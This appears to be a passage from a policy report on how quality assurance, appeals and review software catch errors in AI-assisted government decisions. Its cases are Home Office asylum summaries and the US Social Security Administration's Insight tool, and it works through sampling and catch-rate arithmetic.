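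A marker who starts with the letter is unlikely to notice a threat that it doesn't mention. They will probably check whether what the letter says is supported, and all of it may be accurate.

Norris cited as a safeguard the QA question on whether the caseworker considered every submitted document. This question is useful when a caseworker has overlooked a medical report, but less useful for finding a faulty summary. Read literally, it may not cover the interview transcript, because the Home Office produces that document. A caseworker could also open every document, list each one in the letter and still understand the applicant's account as the summary presented it.

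According to EIN, the legal opinion commissioned by Open Rights Group stresses that both asylum tools "create new text for the Decision-Maker to consider" and do not merely index the existing evidence. A marker can check that the evidence was on the file and that the letter refers to it, but the summary's influence on how the caseworker understands that evidence leaves little trace in the file or the letter.

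The Home Office has not said publicly whether markers know that a caseworker used a summary, whether they can open it, or whether Calibre lets them record it as a cause of an error. Alsherif and Deen note that the department has published no standard operating procedure for either tool. Such a procedure could require caseworkers to declare any summary they used and keep it with the file for QA.

The Home Office reported that none of the reasons cited for decisions that failed QA in the 2024 pilot related to the summary tool, which implies that someone considered whether they did. But the department did not report how many decisions it had sampled or whether the markers saw the summaries. A marker who had not seen the summary could record that the caseworker ignored a threat, but could not know that the tool had left it out.

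QA can therefore find a decision error without finding the tool error behind it. In this example, the marker would probably record a failure to consider a material fact. The caseworker would be told to read the evidence more carefully, which is fair because the rules require them to read all of it. But the tool's maintainers would not learn of the error, and the next summary could have the same gap. A rise in such errors after the tool's introduction would be a reason to investigate, but high turnover and shorter training could also cause such a rise.

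Keeping the summary with the file would solve part of this problem. A marker who found a material fact missing from the decision could look for it in the summary. If the summary also lacked the fact, the tool probably contributed to its omission from the decision. If the summary included it, the caseworker had ignored or rejected it, and the tool did not cause the omission.

### When the marker reads the same summary

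The summary can also mislead a QA reviewer who opens it to find the source of an error. Technical specialists have many cases to check and the same 50-page transcripts to read as caseworkers, so they might reasonably read the summary first to find out what a case is about. If it leaves out the threat, the specialist starts with the same incomplete account as the caseworker, and a decision that ignores the threat looks complete. There is no published evidence on how often Home Office markers use the summaries this way.

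Markers would catch fewer omissions if they relied on the summary instead of reading the transcript. Suppose 100 summaries each have a serious omission and caseworkers miss 40 of them. If markers read the transcripts of all 40 cases and also missed 40% of the omissions, 16 would pass both checks. If they relied on the summaries instead, almost all 40 would pass.

In practice, markers see only about 2% of decisions, so they would see about one of the 40 however they read them. Shared error therefore makes little difference to how many mistakes QA stops. It harms QA much more as a measurement, because a marker who shares the caseworker's misunderstanding of the case gives the decision a good score, which the agency then takes as evidence that the tool is safe.

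The policy search tool can cause the same problem. If it misstates a country note and the marker checks the caseworker's reasoning by asking it a similar question, it may repeat the error and give the marker a matching answer. A marker who opened the note itself might notice the error.

Caseworkers and markers could share an error before AI was introduced. UNHCR found problems with interpreting in half of the interviews it observed, including interpreters who summarised applicants' answers instead of translating them in full. The English transcript then omits something the applicant said, and both the caseworker and the marker read that transcript. Someone who speaks the applicant's language would have to listen to the recording to find the omission. With an AI summary, the fuller source is already on the file in English, so a marker could avoid the shared error by reading the source before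 the summary.

### A randomised test at the Board of Veterans' Appeals

Finding a fault helps the applicant only if someone then corrects it, and ICIBI's 2021 inspection found that this often did not happen. In the first three months of 2020, markers carried out 53% of decision assessments after the decision letter had gone out, and in 2020–21 the figure was 40%. One senior caseworker told inspectors that the department generally did not reverse decisions with the worst score, because by then they were "two months down the line". The Home Office has since tried to mark more decisions before it sends them.

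Even review before a decision goes out may not improve the result. The best evidence comes from the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which hears appeals from veterans who have been refused benefits. For nearly 15 years, a team of full-time lawyers reviewed a random sample of between 5% and 10% of the Board's draft decisions. When they found a legal error, they sent the judge a memorandum so that the judge could correct the draft before the Board issued it. The programme was meant to measure accuracy and to reduce the number of decisions that a higher court sent back.

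Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019), in *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication*, used the random selection as a natural experiment, with data on nearly 600,000 cases from 2003 to 2016. One of the researchers, David Ames, had been chief of the office that ran the reviews. Because chance determined which drafts the team reviewed, the reviewed and unreviewed decisions should have been otherwise alike. If the review removed errors that mattered, veterans should have appealed fewer of the reviewed decisions, or the court should have overturned fewer of them.

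Trained lawyers with time set aside for the task reviewed drafts that the judges could still change, but their review had no appreciable effect on appeals or reversals in court. The sample was large enough to give precise estimates. None of these decisions involved generative AI.

Ho and colleagues concluded from the Board's internal records that the programme was probably ineffective by design, because meeting the Board's accuracy target conflicted with correcting errors. Each error the reviewers recorded lowered the accuracy rate the Board could report, so the Board had a reason to define errors narrowly. Two of the researchers, Ho and Marcus, argued in the opinion article *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer* that the programme gave the Board no incentive to improve and gave Congress no meaningful measure of the Board's performance.

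The result rules out the most direct benefit of QA, that reviewing a draft makes it noticeably more likely to survive an appeal. It does not prove that QA is useless, because the study compares reviewed with unreviewed decisions and would not detect a benefit that reached both groups. Judges may have written every draft more carefully because the team might select it, or applied what they learned from one memorandum to later cases.

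British asylum QA has a similar conflict of interest, since technical specialists mark decisions from units with a 75% target. Their low scores suggest that they have not simply inflated their marks to meet the target. But the Home Office has not published a comparable randomised test of whether its marking improves decisions. Only such a test could separate the effect of the marking from everything else that changed at the same time.

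The Board still checks a random sample of drafts each month, and it monitors what happens to its decisions in the higher court. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that the Board had not fully assessed the underlying causes of common errors. An agency that uses AI tools needs to assess the causes of its errors, because they determine whether it should retrain the caseworker or repair the software.

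### Appeals as a check on decisions and on QA

An appeal avoids some of the weaknesses of internal marking. The applicant knows what happened and what they told the interviewer. With the transcript and the refusal letter, they or their lawyer can point to the page where they described the threat. They have never seen the AI summary, so it cannot mislead them, and they have a much stronger reason than a marker to look for what the letter leaves out.

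But the applicant would have no reason to suspect the summary. Alsherif and Deen report that the Home Office does not tell applicants when it uses AI in their case. A judge may allow the appeal because the caseworker ignored important evidence, without anyone at the hearing knowing that a tool had left that evidence out of the summary. The applicant then gets the right decision, but no one discovers the fault in the tool.

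Appeals also leave mistaken grants unchecked, since someone granted asylum by mistake has no reason to appeal. UNHCR warned of a real risk that the Home Office was making such grants as well as wrongly refusing people who needed protection. If a summary left out a contradiction that should have led to further questions, and the caseworker granted the claim, QA would probably be the only regular check that could detect the omission. This is a strong reason to keep sampling at random from all decisions, however well the appeal system works.

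Even among refusals, the cases that reach a judge are not typical, because some applicants give up, miss the deadline or cannot find a lawyer. The Immigration Act 2014 removed the right of appeal for several other types of immigration decision. ICIBI describes its replacement, administrative review, in which the Home Office reconsiders its own decision. Reviews of decisions made inside the country took 185 days on average, against a standard of 28, according to EIN's *Five reports by independent immigration inspector published*.

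The 6% rate for wrong decisions is a share of all decisions, so it can't be compared directly with the share of appeals that succeed. Thoughts on Immigration calls the 6% rate "unrealistically generous" because the tribunal allowed 39% of the asylum appeals it decided between July and September 2025. The tribunal decided only 49% of the appeals that ended in that quarter. If 1,000 decisions included 500 refusals and led to 400 appeals, the tribunal would decide 196 of those appeals at that rate. Allowing 39% of the 196 would mean 76 successful appeals, or under 8% of the original 1,000 decisions. Some of these would succeed because of new evidence rather than a caseworker's mistake.

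The newsletter's argument is stronger on withdrawals. Another 37% of appeals, or 148 cases in the same example, ended because one side withdrew, and the published statistics do not give the reasons. If half of these ended because the Home Office accepted that its refusal was flawed, the total would rise to 150, or 15% of all decisions, before counting any wrong grants. The assumed numbers of refusals, appeals and flawed refusals are only illustrative, but they show that whether 6% is believable could depend on why appeals were withdrawn.

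Of the refusals that the Home Office's pre-appeal unit withdrew in 2024, 74% were withdrawn because the decision was incorrect or partly flawed. This figure excludes refusals that the unit examined but did not withdraw, and only a limited number of appeals reach the unit. Withdrawals can also understate the number of flawed decisions. Some officials who represent the Home Office at hearings told ICIBI that they were reluctant to withdraw a weak case because they would then have to prepare another one the same day. One said that it was easier to argue the case and lose.

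Appeals could also help an agency to test its own marking. If the tribunal often overturned refusals that had scored QS1, and did so on evidence the caseworker already had, the markers would be missing something. Comparing the transcripts with any AI summaries in those cases might show what they missed. But the Home Office could not readily compare marks with appeal outcomes, because when it moved to its current caseworking system, Atlas, it lost the ability to give decision-making units data on the outcomes of their appeals. Some units found local workarounds, and the department expected to complete a permanent fix by the end of 2025.

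Feedback was weak even before the system changed. In a survey for an earlier inspection, 104 of 111 officials who represent the Home Office at hearings said there were arrangements for passing lessons back to asylum caseworkers, but only nine thought they were effective. The department's quality improvement plan of March 2025 includes central analysis of appeal results. The Home Office also accepted Tuckett's recommendation in 2026 to embed better feedback, which he suggested should cover pre-appeal reviews and tribunal hearings.

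Delays will limit how much caseworkers can learn from appeals. The National Audit Office followed 5,000 claims lodged in January 2023 and found 56% of them still unresolved nearly three years later. Caseworkers who leave typically do so after about 11 months, so many will have gone before a judge rules on their decisions. The AI tool may also have changed by then, but the version used in the case will have summarised many other interviews. An appeal that succeeds because of an omitted fact is therefore a reason to check the tool's other summaries, provided that someone has kept the summary from that case and compares it with the transcript.

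## Software that selects and checks decisions for review

When a QA reviewer reads only one decision in fifty, software can select the decisions most likely to be wrong for review. It can also flag possible faults in a decision for a person to check. The US Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays benefits to people who cannot work because of a disability, uses software for both.

### How Insight reads a disability decision

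A claimant who disagrees with a refusal can ask for a reconsideration and then for a hearing before an administrative law judge. After the hearing, the judge writes instructions, a decision writer turns them into a draft, and the judge reviews and signs it. A claimant who loses can go to the Appeals Council, SSA's highest internal level of appeal. Analysts there study the decision and advise the appeals judges.

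Insight is a program that checks the text of hearing decisions. Kurt Glaze, an SSA attorney with an interest in computer science, proposed it in 2015. *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022) describes how it works. Insight first extracts the findings and reasoning from the text. This is easier because the decisions answer the same five questions in the same order and staff write them in standard templates. Insight then retrieves facts about the claimant, such as date of birth, from SSA's case system. Finally, it uses written rules and machine-learning models to look for about 30 possible quality issues.

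Most of Insight's flags concern breaches of SSA policy or contradictions within the decision. For example, a decision might accept that the claimant cannot lift heavy loads but later treat her as fit for a job that involves lifting them. Each flag links to the relevant policy. Insight does not recommend a remedy, and it shows on-screen reminders that staff should treat its flags as a starting point for their own analysis.

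Decision writers run Insight on drafts, which they can still correct before the judge signs. The Appeals Council's analysts run it on decisions that judges have issued, then recommend that the Council affirm, modify or reverse the decision, or remand it (send it back to a judge).

Glaze and colleagues describe a check on whether an age-related rule cited in the decision applies to the claimant. SSA guidelines direct a finding of "disabled" or "not disabled" based on the claimant's age, education, work experience and remaining capacity for work. Suppose a draft awards benefits under a guideline for people aged 55 or over. Insight finds the guideline in the text, retrieves the claimant's date of birth and calculates that she was 53 throughout the period at issue. The writer sees an alert and checks the date against the file. If the stored date is wrong, the draft was right and the writer can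 ignore the flag. If the date is correct, the writer looks up the guideline for the claimant's real age. When that guideline leads to the same result, the writer only has to change the citation. Otherwise the writer must go back to the judge, because the cited guideline doesn't support the award. If the error reaches the Appeals Council, the same flag can alert an analyst, but correcting the error may then mean remanding the case.

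This check works because the date of birth comes from outside the decision. Glaze and colleagues describe Insight as reading the decision and stored case data, not the medical records, so it has much less to compare with the decision's account of the medical evidence. A decision that ignores an important doctor's report could be consistent, follow the template and raise no flag. A British QA reviewer who reads only the refusal letter has the same trouble noticing that it leaves out a threat. Glaze and colleagues accept that tools like Insight can't match people's accuracy without the same information.

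### The 2019 audit and Insight's current status

The main outside assessment is the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *The Social Security Administration's Use of Insight Software to Identify Potential Anomalies* (2019), an audit of the tool's first two years. It includes a study by the office that supports the Appeals Council of about 50,000 cases from the first five months in which all the office's analysts could use Insight. The analysts used it 55 to 60% of the time. Users recorded an average of 0.9 errors per case, compared with 0.7 for non-users, and finished cases 4.7 days sooner. Appeals judges and officers returned 12.6% of users' cases for quality problems, compared with 21.5% of non-users' cases.

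These differences are large, but analysts chose whether to use Insight, and those who did may already have been more careful or quicker. A trial that gave the tool to randomly chosen analysts would have avoided this problem. The cases may also have differed, because Insight did not work on dismissals or partially favourable decisions.

A second internal study examined two of the flags and found that more than 86% of each flag's alerts pointed to a real problem. This figure, the flags' precision, does not measure how many errors the software missed. One user told the auditors about a decision with several legal errors that Insight had not flagged, and another said it had flagged a decision that followed the rules.

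Less than half of the staff who received the auditors' survey answered it, and 274 of those who did had used Insight. About 80% considered its flags accurate and 74% found them useful. Among Appeals Council staff, 75 said that Insight made them faster and 15 that it made them slower, but among hearing staff 7 said faster and 16 said slower. One user explained that most of the feedback came after the writer had finished the draft, so responding to it meant rewriting.

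SSA measured much less at the hearing offices, where Insight could prevent errors before a judge issued the decision. It counted 6,636 uses between April and August 2018 and recorded which flags appeared, but did not compare the quality of drafts written with and without the tool or track whether Insight reduced remands, its stated goal. The SSA Office of the Inspector General therefore could not determine whether Insight had improved hearing decisions.

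SSA also began by requiring decision writers to use Insight for fully favourable decisions, which claimants have little reason to appeal. SSA's own reviewers checked only 1.6% of favourable hearing decisions before payment in fiscal years 2014 and 2015. Even if Insight had removed many errors from these decisions, the number of remands might have barely changed.

The auditors recommended that SSA develop measures of whether Insight met its goals, consider making it mandatory for Appeals Council analysts, and have its policy office review the flags. SSA agreed to all three. Three years later, Glaze and colleagues still described formal evaluation of Insight's effect on accuracy and remands as limited. This admission is somewhat more credible because the researchers include Glaze, who created Insight, and Gerald Ray, who had helped lead the office where it began. Two US senators, Wyden and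 Crapo, have asked SSA how it measures Insight's success and when the agency would stop using the tool.

Insight remained in use after the audit. The Social Security Administration (2024) listed it in an inventory of AI tools as software for staff at both the hearing and appeal levels. The National Academy of Social Insurance's *Phase One Report* (2025), by a task force on AI in disability benefits, also described it as in use at both levels. This April 2025 report is the latest clear confirmation of its use. According to Newsroom America's *Social Security Administration Redesigns Fully Favorable Disability Hearing Decisions* (2026), SSA announced in October 2026 that it had redesigned the documents for some fully favourable hearing decisions. Such a redesign could require changes to Insight, which relies on a predictable layout to find information in the text.

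### Models that rank decisions by likely error

SSA also uses predictive models at an earlier stage, when state agencies first decide a claim or reconsider it, to choose which decisions its reviewers read. *Types of Federal Quality Reviews* (2026), part of SSA's manual, describes two such reviews. By law, SSA must review at least half of the states' decisions to award disability benefits to adults before they take effect. A model identifies the awards most likely to be wrong, and SSA samples from those. For refusals, SSA chooses how many to review and also uses a model that looks for characteristics associated with errors.

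There are detailed results for the awards. According to the Social Security Administration's *Annual Report on Social Security Pre-effectuation Reviews of Favorable State Disability Determinations*, in the fiscal year 2024 the outcome was:

| | Awards | Share of those reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Made by state agencies | 691,173 | – |
| Reviewed by SSA | 354,496 | 100% |
| Returned to the state for correction | 14,616 | 4.1% |
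| Expected to become refusals | 5,707 | 1.6% |
| Expected to remain refusals after all appeals | 3,143 | 0.9% |

The reviews cost about $74 million, including the resulting appeals, and SSA estimates that they will save $919 million in lifetime benefits. Both figures also cover a much smaller number of reviews of people already receiving benefits. On this estimate, targeted review is good value for the government.

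The reviewers' accuracy is harder to judge. SSA expects about 45% of the awards that become refusals after review to be restored on appeal. Some claimants will succeed because they bring new evidence or their health gets worse, but in other cases the reviewer may have been wrong. An agency that counts every decision its reviewers reverse as a caught error would overstate how well its review works.

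The savings also come only from correcting mistakes in the claimant's favour. The law requires SSA to review half of the awards but leaves the review of refusals to its discretion, and the annual report has no corresponding figures for people whom a state wrongly refused. An agency that adopts error-ranking software has to decide which errors to prioritise, because a model that predicts mistaken awards will not help applicants who were wrongly refused.

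Simple statistics can be a misleading way to choose cases for review. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Administrative Law Judges with the Highest and Lowest Allowance Rates* (2025) examined 24 judges who had awarded benefits unusually often or unusually rarely in 2023. Their rates ranged from 6% to 95%, compared with an average of 57%. For most of these judges, the Appeals Council agreed with over 70% of the decisions it reviewed, and the inspector general concluded that an extreme rate does not by itself indicate wrong decisions. That conclusion is fair, although an agreement rate of 70% still leaves many disputed decisions, and the Council had reviewed very few decisions by some of the judges. SSA also looked more closely at a sample of decisions by 12 of the 24 judges and found problems such as too little evidence for a finding. An unusual rate may be a reason to review a judge's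 decisions, but reviewers still have to read them to tell whether they are wrong.

Other benefits agencies use similar models. The Digital Government Hub's *SNAP QC Data Workshop Summary* (2026) describes one American state's model, which analyses items such as mortgage payments and health insurance premiums to help QA staff choose food assistance cases for review. Immigration and veterans' agencies do not appear to have published results comparable to SSA's.

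### Why targeted review cannot replace a random sample

Targeted review finds more errors per case because it concentrates on the decisions where errors are most common. For the same reason, its results do not represent decisions in general.

Suppose that an agency makes 10,000 decisions, of which 500 (5%) are faulty. A model puts 1,000 decisions in a high-risk group, and 200 of these are faulty (20%). The other 9,000 contain the remaining 300 faulty decisions (3.3%). The agency can afford 500 reviews, and its reviewers recognise every fault they see. It could divide the reviews in several ways:

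| How the agency chooses 500 decisions | Faulty decisions found, on average | Estimate of the overall error rate |
|---|---|---|
| At random from all decisions | 25 | 5%, give or take 1.9 points |
| At random from the high-risk group only | 100 | None |
| 250 at random from each group | 58 | 5%, give or take 2.1 points |

Reviewing only the high-risk group finds four times as many faults as a random sample. But the agency sees an error rate of 20% and cannot work out that the true rate is 5%, because it has read none of the other 9,000 decisions. If it buys a better model the next year, the rate among reviewed decisions may rise to 30% even though caseworkers have made no more mistakes.

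The divided sample avoids this problem. The agency weights each group's error rate by its share of all decisions. One group makes up 10% of decisions and has an error rate of 20%, and the other makes up 90% and has an error rate of 3.3%, so the overall error rate is 5%. The divided sample finds more than twice as many errors as the purely random sample, and its estimate of the overall rate is almost as precise.

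Without a sample of the awards that SSA did not review, its figures give only a range for the overall rate of faulty awards. Reviewers returned 14,616 awards, or 2.1% of all the awards that states made that year. The overall rate would be 2.1% if the unreviewed awards had no faults, and 4.1% if they were faulty as often as the reviewed ones. The true rate should be between the two, provided that the model did better than chance at selecting faulty awards and the reviewers were right.

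SSA measures accuracy through separate QA reviews. Errors that reviewers find in targeted refusals do not count towards a state's accuracy score, although the state must still correct them. This separation reduces the conflict between meeting accuracy targets and finding errors, which Ho and colleagues found at the Board of Veterans' Appeals.

SSA is less careful in its annual report on awards. It writes that reviewers found no deficiency in 98.3% of favourable decisions in its insurance-based programme, but also that they returned 4.4% of the awards they reviewed in that programme as deficient. The 98.3% matches the share of reviewed decisions whose outcome SSA did not expect to change. This treats a deficient decision as sound if the result stands, like the British practice of counting a seriously flawed decision as "correct".

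A random sample becomes more important when an agency gives caseworkers a new AI tool, because error-ranking models learn from mistakes people made without it. For example, if past errors were mostly in long, complicated claims but the tool's summaries sometimes omit a crucial fact from a simple one, the ranking model may rate the simple claim as safe. Reviewers who read only high-risk cases would then see few of the new errors, and the ranking model would get few examples to learn from.

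### How flags can change what people look for

A list of flags may lead reviewers to examine the flagged points and pay less attention to everything else. An analyst could then make an error of omission, missing a legal fault because Insight did not flag it.

Insight may divert users' attention from errors it does not flag, even though users recorded more errors than non-users. The total could rise because users recorded more of the flagged errors, even if they found fewer of the others. SSA could test for this by comparing how many errors users and non-users find of the kinds that Insight has no flag for. If users found fewer, the tool would be diverting their attention. Fifteen users told the auditors that they used Insight mainly to double-check their own analysis, which is probably safer because they look for errors before seeing the flags.

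Risk rankings can influence reviewers too. A reviewer who knows a model has marked a decision as probably wrong may look harder for a fault or exaggerate a minor one. SSA recognised a similar danger when it built a model to predict which pending appeals would succeed. It used the predictions to choose which cases staff worked on first but did not show them to the people deciding those cases. An agency could likewise put high-risk and randomly selected decisions in the same queue without marking which are which.

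Decision writers may learn to clear the software's flags without improving their reasoning. If a flag appeared whenever a draft rejected a doctor's opinion without giving a reason, a writer could remove it by thinking through the opinion and explaining what is wrong with it, or by adding a stock sentence that the opinion "is not consistent with the record". There is no published evidence that SSA's writers add such stock sentences, but the agency's measures might not reveal it if they did. SSA told the auditors that it planned to count how often users changed a decision after seeing a flag. Glaze and colleagues also cite internal studies in which staff corrected more quality issues while drafting. Neither measure can distinguish better reasoning from better wording unless someone reads the changes.

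### AI checking AI-assisted decisions

These problems could get worse when AI also helps write the decision. The National Academy of Social Insurance reported in 2025 that SSA was exploring generative AI to help write disability determinations. Language models are good at following a template and producing a plausible reason for each finding. If Insight raised fewer flags on these drafts, the decisions might be better, or the drafting tool might just be better at avoiding the faults Insight can detect. A draft with no flags could still misstate the medical evidence.

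An agency might use a second language model to check the first. Whether this helps depends partly on what the second model reads. A model that compares a draft only with a summary of the asylum interview would miss anything the summary left out, even if it came from a different company. A human QA reviewer working only from the summary would have the same problem. To catch these omissions, the checker needs the interview transcript.

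Even with the transcript, a checking model similar to the drafting model may repeat its mistake. If the drafting model leaves out a cousin's party membership as incidental, a checker with similar training may also treat it as incidental. The checker's approval could then reassure the caseworker, making the error harder to find. A different model might be more likely to catch the omission, but an agency would have to test this on its own cases. No public agency appears to have published figures on how often one language model catches another's errors in the agency's decisions.

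Insight's simpler methods have an advantage here because language models tend to accept plausible sentences, while a rule that compares a cited age category with a stored date of birth does not. Glaze and colleagues see great potential in newer forms of AI, which could cover issues that are too varied for written rules. An agency that adopts them would still have good reason to keep the simple checks wherever it has reliable data to compare with the text.

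A model trained on another tool's output can also inherit that tool's blind spots. The Social Security Administration's *INSIGHT* (2020), an entry in the US government's data catalogue, describes Insight's output as a source of data on decision quality for other predictive models. If the agency trained an error-ranking model mainly on Insight's flags, the model would learn to find decisions with the faults that Insight already detects. Reviewers would then see more of those faults and fewer that neither tool can detect, unless they also read a random sample of decisions.

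## Measuring how many tool errors get through

However an agency chooses decisions for review, it needs to know how many tool errors remain after all the checks. It can calculate this with a short formula if it knows how often the tool makes errors and how often each check catches them. The Home Office has published some of these figures for asylum summaries, but not the most important one.

### The arithmetic of two checks

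Let *e* be the share of cases in which the tool makes an error and *c* the caseworker's catch rate. Caseworkers miss a share 1 − *c* of the errors, so a share *e*(1 − *c*) of all cases goes forward with an error in it. QA then samples a share *s* of the decisions, and its reviewers catch a share *q* of the errors in the decisions they read. QA therefore removes a share *sq* of the errors that reach it. After both checks, the share of cases that still contain an error is:

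errors left = *e*(1 − *c*)(1 − *sq*)

Take an invented agency with 10,000 cases, where the tool makes an error in 10% of them, caseworkers catch 60% of the errors, QA samples 2% of decisions and reviewers catch 70% of what they see. The tool makes 1,000 errors and 400 pass the caseworker. About 8 of those fall in the QA sample, and reviewers find about 6. The other columns show what happens if either catch rate is lower:

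| | Starting example | Caseworkers catch 40% | Reviewers catch 20% | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool errors | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Errors caseworkers miss | 400 | 600 | 400 | 600 |
| Of those, in the QA sample | 8 | 12 | 8 | 12 |
| Errors QA finds | 5.6 | 8.4 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Errors left | 394 | 592 | 398 | 598 |

The number of errors that get through depends almost entirely on how many the caseworkers catch. If their catch rate falls by 20 points, nearly 200 more errors get through, compared with only four more if the QA reviewers' rate falls by 50 points. Raising the caseworkers' catch rate from 60% to 61% would stop about 10 errors. To stop as many through QA, the agency would have to mark about 5.5% of decisions instead of 2%, or 350 more decisions. Even if it marked every decision, 120 errors would remain.

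Shared error lowers *q*, so the columns in which reviewers catch only 20% of errors could describe reviewers who rely on the faulty summary. Shared error mainly distorts what the agency believes about its error rate. In the starting example, reviewers read 200 decisions and find a tool error in 2.8% of them, compared with 1.2% in the last column. The service in the last column has 50% more errors, yet its QA results look more than twice as good.

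The value of *q* also depends on which errors reviewers see, and caseworkers leave them a harder mix because they catch more of the easy errors. Suppose that half of the 1,000 errors are wrong dates, of which caseworkers catch 90%, and half are omissions, of which they catch 30%. Caseworkers then catch 60% overall and leave 50 wrong dates and 350 omissions. A reviewer with the same skill, working independently from the full transcript, would catch 150 of those 400, or 37.5%. If an agency tested its reviewers on a fresh batch with the original mix of errors and used the resulting 60% as *q*, it would overestimate how many of the remaining errors they catch.

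The formula assumes that someone corrects every error a checker finds, which has not always happened in British asylum quality assurance. It also counts all surviving tool errors, whether or not they change the decision. If one in ten did, the 394 errors would mean about 39 wrong decisions.

For asylum summaries, Tuckett gives the sampling target as 2%, and the specialists' live checks found a failure rate between 15% and 22%. No figure for *c* or *q* has been published. If 20% of 10,000 summaries are faulty, caseworkers receive 2,000 faulty summaries. Catch rates in the controlled experiments ranged from about 20% to 82%. If caseworkers caught errors at those rates, between 360 and 1,600 faulty summaries would go undetected. Sampling 2% of decisions would barely change either number.

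### What a small sample can detect

An agency could avoid estimating *c* and *q* by comparing the quality of decisions made with and without the tool, as the Home Office did in its 2024 pilot of the summaries. This comparison works only if the groups are large enough to distinguish a real difference from chance.

By convention, a difference is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. A study can reliably detect a difference if it would reach significance in at least 80% of repetitions, a figure known as the study's power. For two groups of *n*₁ and *n*₂ decisions, of which a share *p* is satisfactory, the smallest difference a study can reliably detect is roughly:

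2.8 × √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the 5% significance level, and 0.84, for 80% power. In the pilot, caseworkers logged 334 cases with the summary tool and 95 without it, and about half of asylum decisions were satisfactory at the time. The square root is therefore 0.058, and multiplying it by 2.8 gives a smallest detectable difference of about 16 percentage points. If the tool had raised the share of unsatisfactory decisions from 46% to 56%, the pilot would probably not have detected the increase.

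That is the most favourable reading, because it assumes that markers scored every logged case. The Home Office marked only a "dip-sample" and did not publish its size. With 50 decisions in each group, the smallest detectable difference would have been 28 points. Decisions by the same caseworker also tend to be similar, so 95 cases from a small comparison group provide less information than 95 cases from 95 different caseworkers.

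A tool like the one in the invented example would have a far smaller effect than this. In that example, about 4% of decisions contain an error that the caseworker missed. Even if markers noticed every error and marked the decision down, the share of unsatisfactory decisions would rise from 46% by only about two percentage points, because some of those decisions would have been unsatisfactory anyway.

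To reliably detect a rise from 46% to 51%, an agency would need about 1,560 marked decisions in each group, or 3,120 in total. Tuckett's inspectors analysed a routine sample of 3,040 decisions for the year to October 2025. Detecting a rise of two percentage points would take about 9,800 decisions per group, which is more than six years of marking at that rate. Calibre scores are therefore poorly suited to detecting the harm a summary tool is likely to do, however carefully the specialists mark.

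The problem is worse for any one group of applicants. The Home Office found no significant difference in outcomes for the most common nationality in the pilot, but acknowledged the numbers were too small to test every characteristic. If that nationality made up a fifth of the logged cases, the comparison could have reliably detected only gaps of about 36 points or more.

None of the reasons for marking down pilot decisions related to the tool, but this doesn't show that the tool caused no faults. When reviewers find no faults, a rule of thumb for the highest plausible rate is three divided by the number of decisions examined. If markers had examined 60 decisions made with summaries and found no tool-related fault, the true rate could still have been as high as 5%.

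Comparing scores before and after the rollout would give larger numbers, but other things changed over the same years. The share of satisfactory decisions had already risen from 45% to 54% before the summary tool went live. Tuckett also reports that the department's assurance team had found problems with the integrity of the scores, which it attributed to the move between versions of Calibre.

The tool's own error rate is much easier to measure, because it requires estimating one proportion rather than detecting a small difference between two large ones. The 203 live checks gave a 95% interval of about 17% to 28% for the first-review failure rate, and checking four times as many summaries would halve the interval's width. The interval does not account for biased selection or for disagreement between specialists about what counts as a failure.

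### Why override rates do not measure catch rates

Where a tool recommends an outcome, an agency can count how often caseworkers accept it. It is tempting to treat frequent overrides as evidence of vigilance and frequent agreement as evidence of automation bias. Neither follows, because a caseworker may agree with the tool for the good reason that it is right. There are four possibilities:

| | Caseworker accepts | Caseworker rejects |
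|---|---|---|
| Tool right | Correct agreement | Mistaken override |
| Tool wrong | Missed error | Caught error |

The catch rate depends only on the bottom row: it is the number of caught errors divided by all the tool's errors. The override rate adds up the right-hand column and divides it by all cases. Suppose that two offices each handle 1,000 cases and the tool is wrong in 100 of them:

| | Office A | Office B |
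|---|---|---|
| Caught errors | 60 | 10 |
| Missed errors | 40 | 90 |
| Mistaken overrides | 40 | 90 |
| Correct agreements | 860 | 810 |
| Override rate | 10% | 10% |
| Catch rate | 60% | 10% |

Office B's caseworkers reject one recommendation in ten whether it is right or wrong, which is no better than rejecting a tenth of them at random. A manager who saw only the override rate could not tell the two offices apart.

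If the agency has measured the tool's error rate separately, the override rate sets a ceiling on the catch rate, because caseworkers cannot catch more errors than the number of recommendations they reject. If the tool is wrong in 20% of cases and caseworkers override it in 5%, they have caught at most a quarter of its errors. This check takes little effort, and a low ceiling would be strong evidence that many errors get through. As Office B shows, a high ceiling is only weak evidence that caseworkers are catching them.

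Summaries have no override rate because they contain no recommendation to accept or reject. A caseworker may rely on one paragraph and ignore a wrong date in the next. The agency can still use the table by applying it to individual facts. For example, if the summary dates an arrest to 2019 and the transcript gives 2016, a reviewer can check which year the decision was based on.

### Tracing faulty summaries to decisions

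The Home Office could start such a measurement with the 45 summaries that its specialists marked as failing. If caseworkers had used those summaries, reviewers could read the resulting decisions and check whether each fault had carried over. If, for example, caseworkers had corrected the faults in 27 of the 45, the estimated catch rate would be 60%, with a 95% interval from about 46% to 74%. That interval is wide, but much narrower than the range of catch rates consistent with the experiments.

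The reviewers could not count every error missing from a decision as a catch. A wrong date in the summary may be missing from the decision because the caseworker noticed it, because the date did not matter, or because the caseworker never opened the summary. Under the marking rules Illingworth describes, some of the 45 may also have failed only for being unhelpful, and the reviewers would need to look for omissions separately.

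To separate these cases, the agency has to keep each summary and record which version of the tool produced it, whether the caseworker opened it, and when. It can then divide the QA sample into decisions made with the tool and decisions made without it. This is the cheapest of the methods, since it mostly requires storage and an extra field on the marking form. On its own, it cannot show that the tool caused a difference between the two groups, because caseworkers who choose to open the summary may be newer, busier or dealing with longer transcripts than those who don't.

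Keeping these records also creates risks and obligations. The agency would hold a document it knows to be wrong about an applicant, so it must mark the document clearly and keep it away from later decision-makers. If managers used the log to discipline people, caseworkers would learn to leave the transcript open on the screen without reading it. A reviewer who finds that a fault carried over into a refusal must do more than record it, because the department has to reconsider the claim.

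Agencies have little reason to collect figures that might embarrass them. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, proposes giving American agencies an incentive to audit their AI tools against set standards by having courts defer more readily to those that do. Each agency would keep a dossier on a tool's purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions. The dossier would be of limited use for measuring how many errors get through if the audit covered only the tool's accuracy and not what caseworkers did with its errors.

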